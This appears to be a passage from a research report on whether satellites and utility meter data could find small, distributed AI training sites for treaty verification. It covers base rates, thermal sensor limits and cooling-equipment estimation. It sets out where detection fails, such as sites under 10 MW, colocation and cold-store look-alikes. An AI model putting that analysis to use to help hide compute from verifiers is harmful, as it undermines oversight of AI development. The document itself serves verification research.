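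Most of these rooms are far too small to resemble a training site. *Shining a Light on Small Data Centers in the U.S.* (Ganeshalingam, Shehabi and Desroches, 2017) analysed the EIA's 2012 building survey and found that the vast majority of small data centers had only one or two servers. It assumed an average of 180 watts per server. At that rate, about 500 servers draw 90 kW, and only about 2,000 buildings in the survey's national estimate had that many. With storage, networking and inefficient cooling, fewer than 250 servers could bring the total to 100 kW, so probably more than 2,000 server rooms drew that much. That is compatible with a third of Pilz and Heim's worldwide range, which would be 3,000 to 10,000.

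### Hospitals, supermarkets, factories and mines

The next table gives the estimated average load of some other buildings that run day and night, with an office for comparison. The estimates use rounded, typical American values for floor area and electricity use per square foot. Individual buildings can easily differ from these values by a factor of two.

| Building | Floor area, square feet | kWh per square foot per year | Average load | When it draws more |
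|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 100,000 | 15 | 170 kW | working hours |
| Hotel | 100,000 | 15 | 170 kW | mornings and evenings |
| Supermarket | 45,000 | 50 | 260 kW | opening hours, hot days |
| Cold store | 100,000 | 25 | 290 kW | hot days |
| Hospital | 250,000 | 30 | 860 kW | daytime |

A 0.4 MW training site draws more than the supermarket and about half as much as the hospital. The United States has roughly 40,000 supermarkets and 6,000 hospitals. Telephone exchanges draw from tens of kilowatts to more than a megawatt, depending on how much equipment they hold. Factories that run three shifts draw from 100 kW for workshops to several hundred megawatts for aluminium smelters.

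Most of the known cryptocurrency mines are very large. The EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mines in the United States. The often-quoted total of 10,275 MW covers only the 101 mines whose maximum load the agency could establish, an average of about 100 MW each. The EIA found the mines through company reports, trade publications, news articles and mining companies' letters to Congress, which tend to leave out small operators. It noted that mines are hard to find among millions of electricity customers because they can be as small as a single workstation, and that they often move in search of cheaper power. No newer official count has replaced this one. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

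Koopmanschap and Barten write that the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers among which a steady 100 kW load would not stand out. The building survey suggests that this is too high. According to EIA's *Table B4. Census region and division, number of buildings, 2018* (2021), nearly half of all commercial buildings have 5,000 square feet or less, and only about 745,000 have more than 25,000. At 15 kWh per square foot a year, a building needs almost 60,000 square feet to average 100 kW. Even counting supermarkets and other smaller buildings that use a lot of electricity, probably only a few hundred thousand average 100 kW or more. Many of those are offices and shops whose load drops at night. A reasonable guess is that around 100,000 customers have a steady load of this size, though the true number could be several times higher or lower.

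### AI work inside existing data centers

These counts assume that each training site has its own electricity account. But a company can install AI chips in a data center that has been running for years, and then the utility sees no new customer.

This happens routinely in colocation data centers, where the owner provides the building, power, cooling and security, and customers install their own servers in the racks. Pilz and Heim estimated that such buildings hold 30 to 50% of the world's computing hardware. The utility's customer is normally the building's owner, so the building's meter records everyone's equipment together. In a data center that draws 23 MW, the average in the Harvard-led study, a 0.4 MW training site would add less than 2%. Utilities also expect the load to grow, because data centers fill up over several years.

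A site's total power use may hardly change if AI servers replace older equipment. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, as much as about 57 ordinary servers at 180 watts each. The 36 AI servers at one site in the worked example would use about as much power as 2,000 ordinary ones.

Pilz and Heim considered it infeasible to separate AI data centers from the rest, because the same building may serve both purposes and the servers look much alike from outside. Campuses like Abilene are now an exception, but smaller data centers remain mixed. Synergy Research Group reports that companies' own data centers, which hold 32% of the world's capacity, are growing again after a long period of almost no growth, partly because companies are installing AI chips in them. ABI Research expects ordinary computing to take up the larger share of active capacity by 2035, even at the AI-focused neoclouds.

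The addition would not be visible in national totals either. Smith and colleagues expect American data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. If that growth is spread evenly, average load rises by about 24 MW every day. The entire 40 MW run in the worked example equals less than two days of this growth.

A verifier would therefore have to ask the data center's operator instead of the utility. Colocation operators sell power by the rack or by the room, so they usually know how much each customer draws, and their staff can see the equipment. There are also far fewer data centers than steady electricity customers. Hatfield reports that 89% of existing American data centers are within five miles of another one, which would make them quicker to inspect. If the operator cooperates, a training site inside a known data center may be easier to find than one in an ordinary building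 with its own meter.

The load of server rooms inside offices and hospitals is harder to determine because the owner may not meter them separately. The trade magazine Buildings points out that their energy use often goes unnoticed for this reason. The main meter would still show an added 100 kW, which would raise the load of the hospital in the table by 12% and that of the office by almost 60%. A new wing, electric heating or a row of car chargers could have the same effect.

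### AI servers in homes and shops

Some companies now want to place AI servers in ordinary buildings because the buildings already have an electricity supply. Fierce Network's *AI's power crunch is forcing data centers into unconventional places* describes two, Span in California and Heata in Britain, which are experimenting with small servers in homes and small businesses. The servers provide computing capacity to cloud companies, and their waste heat warms rooms or water.

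The idea is at a very early stage. Vik Malyala of the server manufacturer Supermicro told Fierce Network that companies still need to work out how to pay homeowners. He also questioned whether home internet connections have enough bandwidth for servers in different houses to work together. Noise could also be a problem. Malyala still thinks such networks could gradually grow to use about as much power as a large data center. If each home had a server with eight H100s that drew an average of 7.8 kW, about 13,000 homes would draw 100 MW.

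A server of that size would raise an average American home's load about sevenfold and make it much flatter. Today a utility might reasonably find such a load odd. As lawful AI servers spread, the same reading will more often have an innocent explanation, and a test tuned on older data will produce more false alarms.

These networks also physically resemble distributed training, since one company controls many small sites over the internet. But the company has a list of the host buildings, because it has to pay the hosts and maintain the hardware. A verifier with that list could exclude those addresses, if it had another way to check what the company runs there.

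Opposition to large data centers may increase the number of lawful small ones, because developers who can't build one large site may choose several smaller ones. Fierce Network reports that New York has banned construction of data centers of 50 MW or more for a year, and Hatfield notes that people in at least 38 American jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers in the 2026 midterm elections.

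### Why a good test can still give mostly false alarms

Suppose 100 training sites are hidden among 100,000 customers with similar loads. The base rate, the share of candidates that are training sites, is 0.1%. A verifier's test detects 90% of training sites and wrongly flags 5% of the other customers.

The test flags 90 of the 100 training sites. It also flags about 5,000 of the other 99,900 customers, or 5%. Fewer than 2% of the flagged customers are training sites, even though the test classifies about 95% of customers correctly. If there were only 10 training sites, the test would flag 9 of them and still flag about 5,000 other customers.

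In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of training sites that the test catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is small, f matters far more than s. Raising s from 90% to 100% would add only 10 true alarms, while cutting f from 5% to 1% would remove about 4,000 of the 5,000 false ones.

The next table keeps s at 90% and varies f. The last column assumes ten inspection teams that each visit two sites per working day.

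| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Working days to visit every flagged customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% | 254 |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% | 54 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 5 |

A 100-day run contains about 70 working days. These teams could visit every flagged customer in that time only if the false-alarm rate were about 1.3% or less. Even then, most visits would be to hospitals, cold stores and other innocent customers, which a government might not tolerate for long. For at least half the visits to find a training site, the rate would have to be about 0.09%, more than 50 times lower than in the original example.

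The verifier may not need to visit every flagged customer. If it inspects them in random order, it will reach the first training site after about 56 visits on average, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The ten teams could make those visits in three days. Without any test, they would need about 990 visits. Finding one site could be enough if its network connections or purchase records lead to the others. Finding none would also be informative, because if the population contained 100 training sites, there would be only a 5% chance of inspecting about 170 flagged customers without finding one. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a training site, which will become harder as more shops and offices have their own AI servers.

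The size of the sites changes the result as much as the quality of the test does. If a 1 GW run used 100 sites of 10 MW, they might be hidden among 2,000 customers with similar loads instead of 100,000. The original test would then give 90 true alarms and 95 false ones, so inspectors could visit every flagged site in about two weeks.

For smaller sites, the verifier needs a false-alarm rate lower than anyone has yet demonstrated on ordinary electricity customers. The Iranian tests on hidden cryptocurrency mines had far higher error rates, and Kimpson and colleagues came close only in simulations of a data center with its own fast meter. Repeating the test a month later would remove few of the false alarms, because a cold store that looks like a training site in May will probably look like one in June. The verifier needs a second kind of evidence that distinguishes the cold store from the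 training site.

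## Detecting waste heat from satellites and aircraft

Heat is an obvious second kind of evidence when a cold store and a training site have nearly identical electricity readings. Both release heat outdoors, and a satellite with an infrared camera can record it without anyone's permission. Each of the 100 sites in the worked example releases about 0.4 MW of heat around the clock. Whether a sensor detects this heat depends mostly on the size and temperature of the warm surfaces in its view.

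### How an infrared sensor measures temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. A perfect emitter radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. This comes to about 391 watts per square metre at 15 °C and 448 at 25 °C.

The atmosphere absorbs most infrared wavelengths but lets two bands through fairly well: the mid-wave band, at about 3 to 5 micrometres (μm), and the long-wave band, at about 8 to 14 μm. Each pixel in a detector turns the radiation it receives into an electrical signal, which calibration converts to a temperature. According to constellr's *LST precision cal val procedure*, engineers calibrate a sensor before launch against blackbodies, which are near-perfect emitters at known temperatures. They also measure its noise and drift, and check for damaged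 pixels and stray light.

Thermal images record brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give the same reading. Concrete, soil and water are nearly perfect emitters, but bare metal emits far less, so it looks colder than it is. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* shows night images that a British team took from a light aircraft at 2,400 metres. In these images, small lakes look bright because they cool more slowly than the land, while dark shapes around a dock are probably buildings with metal roofs. A running cooling unit with a bare metal casing could look cold for the same reason.

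At 15 °C a surface emits about eight times as much radiation at 11 μm as at 4.5 μm, but a telescope of a given size sees finer detail at the shorter wavelength. Radiation at 4.5 μm also rises faster with temperature, by almost 4% per degree instead of 1.6%. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, chose the mid-wave band. Reflected sunlight interferes with this band during the day, so SatVu uses 3.7 to 5 μm at night and only 4.5 to 5 μm in daylight.

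A mid-wave sensor is less suited to measuring exact temperatures. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, explain that accurate sea-surface temperatures require two long-wave channels, near 11 and 12 μm, because the difference between them shows how much radiation water vapour has absorbed. A verifier looking for warm equipment on a roof can do without this correction, because only the contrast between the equipment and the roof matters, and the sensor views both through the same air.

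### A small warm object in a large pixel

A pixel records a single value for everything inside it. Suppose that an object of area a is ΔT warmer than its surroundings and lies in a pixel of area A. If L(T) is the radiation from a surface at temperature T, and L′(T) is its increase per degree, the pixel receives

(a/A) × L(T + ΔT) + (1 − a/A) × L(T) ≈ L(T) + (a/A) × ΔT × L′(T)

The pixel therefore looks as if its whole area had warmed by

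apparent warming ≈ (a / A) × ΔT

A commercial air-cooled chiller or condenser that can shed 0.4 MW covers roughly 10 m². If its surface is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, it adds 0.01 °C (10/10,000 × 10 °C) to a pixel 100 metres wide and about 8 °C (10/12.25 × 10 °C) to a pixel 3.5 metres wide.

The next table applies the formula to other sites, assuming 25 m² of cooling equipment per megawatt, all of it 10 °C warmer than its surroundings and grouped as closely as possible.

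| Heat released | Area of cooling equipment | 500 m pixel | 100 m pixel | 3.5 m pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 2.5 m² | 0.0001 °C | 0.0025 °C | 2 °C |
| 0.4 MW | 10 m² | 0.0004 °C | 0.01 °C | 8 °C |
| 1 MW | 25 m² | 0.001 °C | 0.025 °C | 10 °C |
| 10 MW | 250 m² | 0.01 °C | 0.25 °C | 10 °C |
| 100 MW | 2,500 m² | 0.1 °C | 2.5 °C | 10 °C |

A sensor's noise-equivalent temperature difference is the smallest contrast it can separate from its own noise. For Landsat, the American satellites with 100-metre thermal pixels, this is about 0.1 °C or better, roughly ten times the signal from a 0.4 MW site. Averaging 100 images would reduce the noise to match the signal, but a satellite that passes every 16 days would take more than four years to collect them. Landsat could detect the 0.25 °C from a 10 MW site, but neighbouring patches of grass and asphalt often differ by several degrees, so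 a verifier would need images from before and after the site opened.

The 10 m² unit is much easier to detect with a 3.5-metre pixel, which it would warm by 8 °C at best. ESA, the European Space Agency, reports that SatVu's first satellite could distinguish temperature differences of 2 °C or better. If the unit straddles four pixels equally, however, each warms by only 2 °C. UP42's *HotSat-1, 2023 archive* gives a pixel size of 6.8 metres when the satellite looked 45 degrees to the side, which would reduce the signal to about 2.2 °C. The telescope also blurs the image. From a height of about 500 km, a mirror must be about 0.8 metres wide to separate details 3.5 metres apart at 4.5 μm, and a narrower mirror would spread part of the unit's radiation into neighbouring pixels. This kind of sensor could therefore detect a 0.4 MW site under good conditions, while a 100 kW site is at the limit of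 what it could detect.

Little of a site's waste heat leaves as radiation. A 10 m² surface that is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings radiates about 570 watts net, or 0.14% of the heat from a 0.4 MW site. Fans carry away nearly all the rest in roughly 33 cubic metres of warm air per second. Air is almost transparent in the bands that satellites use, so the camera records the warm metal and hardly any of the exhaust. A thermal image can show that equipment is running, but it gives only a poor estimate of the equipment's heat output.

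### Sun, wind, cloud and timing

At noon in summer, a dark roof can be 30 °C warmer than the air, so a cooling unit only 10 °C warmer than the air looks like a cool patch. The best images come from the hours before dawn, after concrete and asphalt have lost most of the day's heat. The World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite* lists noon as the time when SatVu's current satellite crosses the equator heading north. Its other crossing is therefore around midnight, which is better than noon but earlier than ideal.

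The temperature of the roof itself is a poor indicator of what is underneath. If the air inside is 20 °C warmer than outside, about 6 watts per square metre pass through a well-insulated roof. A light wind removes about 20 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, so the roof is only 0.3 °C warmer than it would be over an unheated building. A stronger wind reduces the difference further. Wind has less effect on the temperature of cooling equipment, because fans already move air through it.

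Cloud blocks infrared radiation in both bands. As a result, missing values are very common in daily surface temperatures from MODIS, a NASA instrument with 1 km pixels, according to *Fully Bayesian inference for spatiotemporal data with the multi-resolution approximation* (2020). During a 100-day run, one Landsat satellite passes over a site about six times. If half the passes are cloudy, the verifier gets three images, all taken in daylight at about the same hour.

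SatVu's first satellite could photograph a site at 40 degrees latitude every one or two days, according to UP42's archive page, but only if an operator pointed it there. Each scene covers about 16 km², so a complete survey of the roughly 270,000 km² of urban land in the United States would take about 17,000 cloudless scenes. Satellites with fine pixels are therefore better suited to checking a list of addresses than to searching a country.

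### Which instruments are available

The table compares the main options. The noise figures for the three NASA instruments are approximate, and those for drones are typical of commercial cameras.

| Instrument | Launched | Thermal pixel | Noise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS (on two satellites) | 1999 and 2002 | 1 km | 0.1 °C or better | whole Earth, daily |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 2013 and 2021 | 100 m | 0.1 °C or better | all land, every 16 days per satellite |
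| ECOSTRESS (for the International Space Station) | 2018 | about 70 m | about 0.1 °C | every few days, at varying hours |
| HotSat-2 (SatVu) | March 2026 | 3.5 m | 2 °C or better for HotSat-1 | chosen scenes of about 16 km² |
| Drone | – | about 10 cm | about 0.05 °C | one site per flight |

Commercial thermal imaging at 3.5 metres has been available only intermittently. HotSat-1 launched in June 2023 and stopped working that December, when its thermal imager failed. HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, and on June 29 SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported that it had begun commercial operations. WMO lists the satellite as operational. Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer* reports that SatVu planned to launch HotSat-3 in 2026 and eventually wants ten satellites, which could image a site up to 20 times a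 day. Hydrosat (2026) has announced the Osiris constellation, which would provide daily thermal coverage over broad areas.

More satellites would shorten the wait for a clear night and let a verifier check whether equipment stays warm at all hours, but they would not improve the images' resolution.

Aircraft and drones fly low enough that pixel size no longer limits detection. At 10 cm per pixel, the 10 m² unit covers about 1,000 pixels, enough to show which of its fans are running. Police have long used airborne thermal cameras to look for indoor cannabis farms. But as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a state can deny overflight, which rules out aircraft where a verifier would most need them. A drone also has to get close to each building, so someone has to choose which buildings to inspect before flying it.

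### Equipment seen running and not running

The best-known thermal image of a computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest American data centers. SatVu (2025) released the 3.5-metre-resolution image in December 2025. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out, and SatVu could tell which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu did not name the owner, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to Riot Platforms' mine, which uses about 700 MW, and that HotSat-1 probably took the picture in 2023.

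Rockdale uses 1,750 times as much power as one site in the worked example. If its cooling equipment were as compact as the table assumes, it would fill more than 1,400 3.5-metre pixels, enough for an analyst to compare rows of equipment and see a pattern. A 0.4 MW site would produce one warm pixel or a few slightly warm ones, which could equally come from a kitchen vent or an idling truck. Even at Rockdale, the link to bitcoin came from public knowledge about the town, since the chillers and transformers would be just as warm if the machines inside were training AI.

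HotSat-2's published images are also of large sites, including a data center in Abilene, Texas, shown in UP42's *SatVu*. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes activity at an oil refinery in Cuba two days before the government announced that it had produced fuel from domestic crude. SatVu has not published a comparable test on small commercial buildings. A verifier would want to know how often the satellite misses a running cooling unit on such a building or mistakes something else for one.

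Thermal images can also show that a site is not running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports a drone flight on March 9, 2026 over a campus of the AI cloud company Nebius in Vineland, New Jersey. Industry records listed the first 50 MW building as operational since October 2025. Images from the drone showed that building's rooftop cooling units installed but uniformly cold. A second building, supposedly running since February, was still a steel frame.

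SynMax sells these surveys, so it has an interest in showing that other records are wrong, but the steel frame needs little interpretation. The finding about the first building is also convincing, because a working 50 MW building would have rows of warm units. That finding applies only to the day of the flight, though. A single cold unit at a small site is weaker evidence, because it may be a spare, or its metal casing may emit too little radiation for its temperature to show.

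SynMax schedules one or two thermal flights a week. At two a week, it would take almost 50 years to visit the roughly 5,000 customers flagged by the test in the previous section. A government could fly many more drones, but it would still have to narrow the list by other means.

### Warming of the land around data centers

If data centers warmed the land for kilometres around them, a coarse sensor could detect them without resolving the equipment. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) reported such warming in *The data heat island effect*. They used MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024, reconstructed on a 500-metre grid, and a database of more than 11,000 data centers. To avoid other sources of heat, they kept only the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. They averaged the temperatures by month and removed seasonal effects, then compared each location's temperature with its average over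 the previous years.

The surface warmed by an average of 2.07 °C after a data center opened, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The warming averaged 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and was still measurable at 10 km. Marinoni and colleagues estimated that more than 340 million people could be affected.

Waste heat is an unlikely cause because data centers release too little of it. A surface at 15 °C that warms by 1 °C radiates about 5.4 watts more per square metre. Keeping a circle with a 4.5 km radius (64 km²) 1 °C warmer would therefore take about 340 MW for the extra radiation alone, not counting any heat the wind carries off. The 403 American data centers in the Harvard-led study average 23 MW, about a fifteenth of that.

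Masley, a blogger, argues that the warming almost certainly comes from the surface of the buildings rather than from waste heat, and that any large building would have the same effect. Uptime Institute notes that Marinoni and colleagues attribute the warming to waste heat only implicitly. Their method compares each place with its own past, but not with similar places where someone built a warehouse instead, so it can't separate the effect of servers from that of replacing a field with roofs and car parks. The timing is the best evidence for waste heat, since the average temperature jumps when operations start, whereas new roofs and paving should have an effect from construction onward.

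In a later study in *Environmental Research Letters*, a team led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation added the missing comparison with control sites. The team used 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centers near Tokyo and separated day from night. Harper (2026) summarises the results in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*.

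By day, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data center opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to detect, the temperature change directly above the buildings was negligible, and warming across the whole cluster stayed below 0.3 °C. In drier and more continental climates, night-time warming appeared during construction, before any servers were running, and matched the warming around warehouses. The team calculated that regional warming on the scale reported earlier would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centers can release.

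Jing's study covers twelve sites in one region, a small sample compared with several thousand, but its controls and night-time measurements make it the better test of waste heat. It also shows that a new building can warm or cool the ground, depending on what was there before.

Warming of the air close to a site is more plausible. Jing's team accepts that exhaust can warm the air by up to 1 °C within a few hundred metres of concentrated vents in dry climates. DW reports that researchers in Phoenix, Arizona, found air up to 2 °C warmer, with effects as far as half a kilometre away. Researchers told CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* (2026) that residents of Slough, near London, are probably feeling the heat of a large cluster of data centers. All these findings concern large data centers or clusters of them, and satellites that measure surface temperature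 don't record warm air directly, so the ground around a 0.4 MW site would give a verifier no usable signal.

### Warm equipment on an ordinary building

A thermal image can often show whether cooling equipment is running, which an ordinary photograph cannot. Before dawn on a cold night, most offices and shops have their air conditioning off, while a training site's cooling units are still warm. A verifier with several images taken at such times could rule out many buildings.

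Many of these would be the same buildings that meter readings had already ruled out, because their electricity use also falls at night. Koopmanschap and Barten treat overhead images and power records as independent sources that narrow the list further when combined. Heat images are less independent of power records than images of visible equipment are, because a building's heat largely follows its electricity use. Cold stores, hospitals and other customers with steady electricity use would stay on both lists.

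Comparing the heat a site releases with the electricity it draws could, in principle, distinguish a cold store from a training site. A training site's cooling units release about as much heat as the site consumes in electricity, whereas a refrigeration system also releases the heat it has removed from the store. A system that removes two units of heat for each unit of electricity releases three units of heat. The condensers of a cold store that draws 290 kW could then release up to 870 kW, more than twice as much as the 0.4 MW training site. But a thermal image can't measure the total heat released, because nearly all of it leaves in the moving air. A verifier would have to measure the temperature and flow of the exhaust at the unit, which normally requires access to the property.

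Thermal images are most useful where meter readings are missing or misleading, such as at a site that generates its own power. Part of a gas engine's heat leaves through an exhaust pipe far hotter than any condenser. One square metre of metal 100 °C hotter than its surroundings raises the temperature reading of a 3.5-metre pixel by at least 8 °C, if the metal radiates heat well. An engine running day and night behind a building with a small electricity bill would deserve a closer look, although greenhouses and factories also run such engines.

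### What classified sensors might add

Intelligence agencies may have better thermal sensors than any company, but governments do not publish how many thermal satellites they have or the pixel size and noise of the sensors. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agencies could survey thousands of small buildings or only inspect a few chosen ones. Demand for sharper thermal images is growing. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) describes a programme to develop high-resolution thermal imaging for governments' own intelligence and surveillance missions.

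Optics limit the finest detail a satellite can separate to about 1.22 times the wavelength, multiplied by the distance and divided by the width of the mirror. At a height of 500 km, a 2.4-metre mirror, as wide as the Hubble Space Telescope's, could separate details about 1.1 metres apart at a wavelength of 4.5 μm. A satellite with this mirror and low enough noise could show the cooling unit of a 100 kW site on a cloudless night, but a supermarket's condenser of the same size and temperature would look much the same.

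## Cooling equipment and water use at small sites

An analyst can count a condenser's fans in a sharp daylight photograph and use their number and size to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, which a thermal image does not reveal. The verifier can then compare that capacity with the building's likely needs. For example, 0.4 MW of cooling has an obvious use in a supermarket but not in a small workshop.

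### From the chip to the outdoor air

In many server rooms, fans blow cool air through the servers, and air conditioners inside the room cool the air again. The Rockefeller Institute's *Cloud, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026) describes these computer-room air conditioners as the traditional system. Liquid-cooled AI servers pass their heat to a water loop instead. Both systems must release the heat to the outdoor air, and the amount of heat largely determines which machine is used to do this.

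A packaged air conditioner holds a whole refrigeration circuit in one box, usually on the roof. Its compressor squeezes the refrigerant until it is hotter than the outdoor air, and fans blow air over a coil to carry off the heat. A split system works the same way but has only the condenser (the hot coil and its fans) outdoors. An air-cooled chiller is a larger machine that chills water and pipes it indoors.

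Large sites often use water-cooled chillers, which usually stand indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These chillers send their heat to a cooling tower outside, where a fan draws air through falling water. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest.

Liquid-cooled chips can run on water at about 40 °C. In many climates, the operator can therefore use a dry cooler, which has no compressor and consists of little more than coils and fans. From above, a dry cooler looks much like an air-cooled chiller.

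### Equipment at 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

Koopmanschap and Barten used manufacturers' designs to work out which equipment a site of each size would normally have. They used a 2018 government survey to see how common that equipment is on American commercial buildings. The cooling-tower figures come from EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024).

| Site | Usual equipment outdoors | Share of buildings with this type | Share of floor space |
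|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | large cooling towers | 3% (43% of those above 200,000 square feet) | 17% |
| 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | 3% (central chillers of all kinds) | 19% |
| 100 kW | packaged units or small condensers | 43% (packaged units) | 58% |

A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres (21,500 square feet). Koopmanschap and Barten consider an array of cooling towers on such a small building anomalous. But about 3% of the 5.9 million buildings at or below 200,000 square feet have cooling towers. That is about 175,000 buildings, compared with about 21,000 larger ones. A verifier who flagged every small building with a cooling tower would have too many to inspect.

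The amount of cooling is a better clue. An ordinary office needs roughly 0.1 kW of cooling per square metre, while a 10 MW site occupying 2,000 square metres needs 5 kW, about 50 times as much. This comparison still works when the operator chooses different equipment. Abilene, for example, uses air-cooled chillers even though it is more than 100 times larger than a 10 MW site.

At 1 MW, one or two air-cooled chillers are enough. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as unremarkable on a small or mid-size building because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same machines. But they may stand out at a site with its own building. VertPro's *How to Identify Cooling Type* (2023), a guide for property owners, describes central chillers as most common on offices and shops above 150,000 square feet, and packaged units as most common on smaller ones. A megawatt of cooling would serve an ordinary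 office of about 10,000 square metres. At the density of the 10 MW example, the computing equipment would need only 200 square metres, so an analyst would see chillers sized for an office block beside a building the size of a large house.

The mismatch disappears when the hardware is in part of a larger building. By the same rule of thumb, the 250,000-square-foot hospital described earlier would need about 2.3 MW of cooling, so another 1 MW would look like a generous reserve or a new operating wing.

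A 100 kW site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. One manufacturer's version has two to six indoor cooling units, with condensers outside like those of ordinary commercial air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing distinctive about its exterior. A standalone container with that much cooling might attract attention, but a 1,000-square-metre shop normally has 100 kW of cooling. About 2.6 million American commercial buildings have packaged units, according to the EIA.

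Each 0.4 MW site in the worked example falls between these cases. It could use a single air-cooled chiller or about half a dozen large packaged units.

### Estimating IT power from fans

Epoch AI has developed the most detailed public method for turning photographs of cooling equipment into megawatts. Its analysts first identify the type of equipment, then count the units and their fans and measure the fans' diameter and the space each unit takes up. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products gives the cooling capacity of each unit. The rest is simple arithmetic:

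IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove. Peak PUE is the facility's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that the team focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

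One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is about 4.4 kW of heat for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permitted flow corresponds to 212 MW. Each fan accounts for about 15 MW of cooling, enough for more than 35 of the sites in the worked example.

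Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had used some of the same figures to adjust the model, so errors at new sites may be larger.

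For an example site with 370 kW of IT power, Epoch AI's usual margin of a factor of 1.4 would put the estimate between about 260 and 520 kW. Spare equipment also distorts estimates more at small sites. If a site needs two cooling units and has a third in reserve, counting all three overstates its needs by half, while counting one spare at a site with 50 units adds only about 2%.

### Buildings the method cannot read

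The estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW. The analysts noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The same mistake on a small building with a few fans might produce a plausible figure.

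Some data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips without visible fans, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power. But the old design may remain practical for a small site with a modest number of chips.

Image resolution also limits how well fans can be counted. Epoch AI recommends pixels of 30 cm or less, and the Federation of American Scientists finds that the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only in images sharper than that. The federation studied mainly data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and it warns that smaller ones in existing buildings may lack clear visual signatures.

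The price of images is less of an obstacle. The Federation gives a range of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Imaging all 270,000 square kilometres of urban land in the United States once would therefore cost between $4 million and perhaps $80 million. A government could afford that, but its analysts would still have to decide which of several million cooling units to visit.

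Photographs work well at sites not far above 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists an IT power of 16 MW for a campus with three finished buildings. Analysts counted 17 cooling units on the roof of a fourth building while its shell was still under construction. A verifier who photographs such a site regularly can spot new capacity before it starts running.

### Growing coverage of large sites

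In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, the share had risen to 46%, even though the total was growing quickly.

The survey is good evidence that a small team with public sources can find many large data centers. It is much weaker evidence about small ones, because it concentrates on the largest sites and many of its discoveries begin with a news report or a company announcement. For example, the team learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Analysts then searched Madison County for cleared land and recognised the new buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. For an undeclared site in a converted workshop, analysts would have no announcement to start from and no familiar design to look for.

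### What a missed sample of four can prove

The claim that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW rests on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every facility in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

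A classifier that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time, and one that found 30% would do so about 24% of the time. Four misses therefore make it unlikely that the classifier is good at finding small sites, but they don't prove that the task is impossible. A university cluster is also a special case because it probably shares a building with laboratories or offices.

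The sample also does not show the size at which detection fails. It contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many facilities it covers. If there were ten, a classifier that normally found only 75% would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all.

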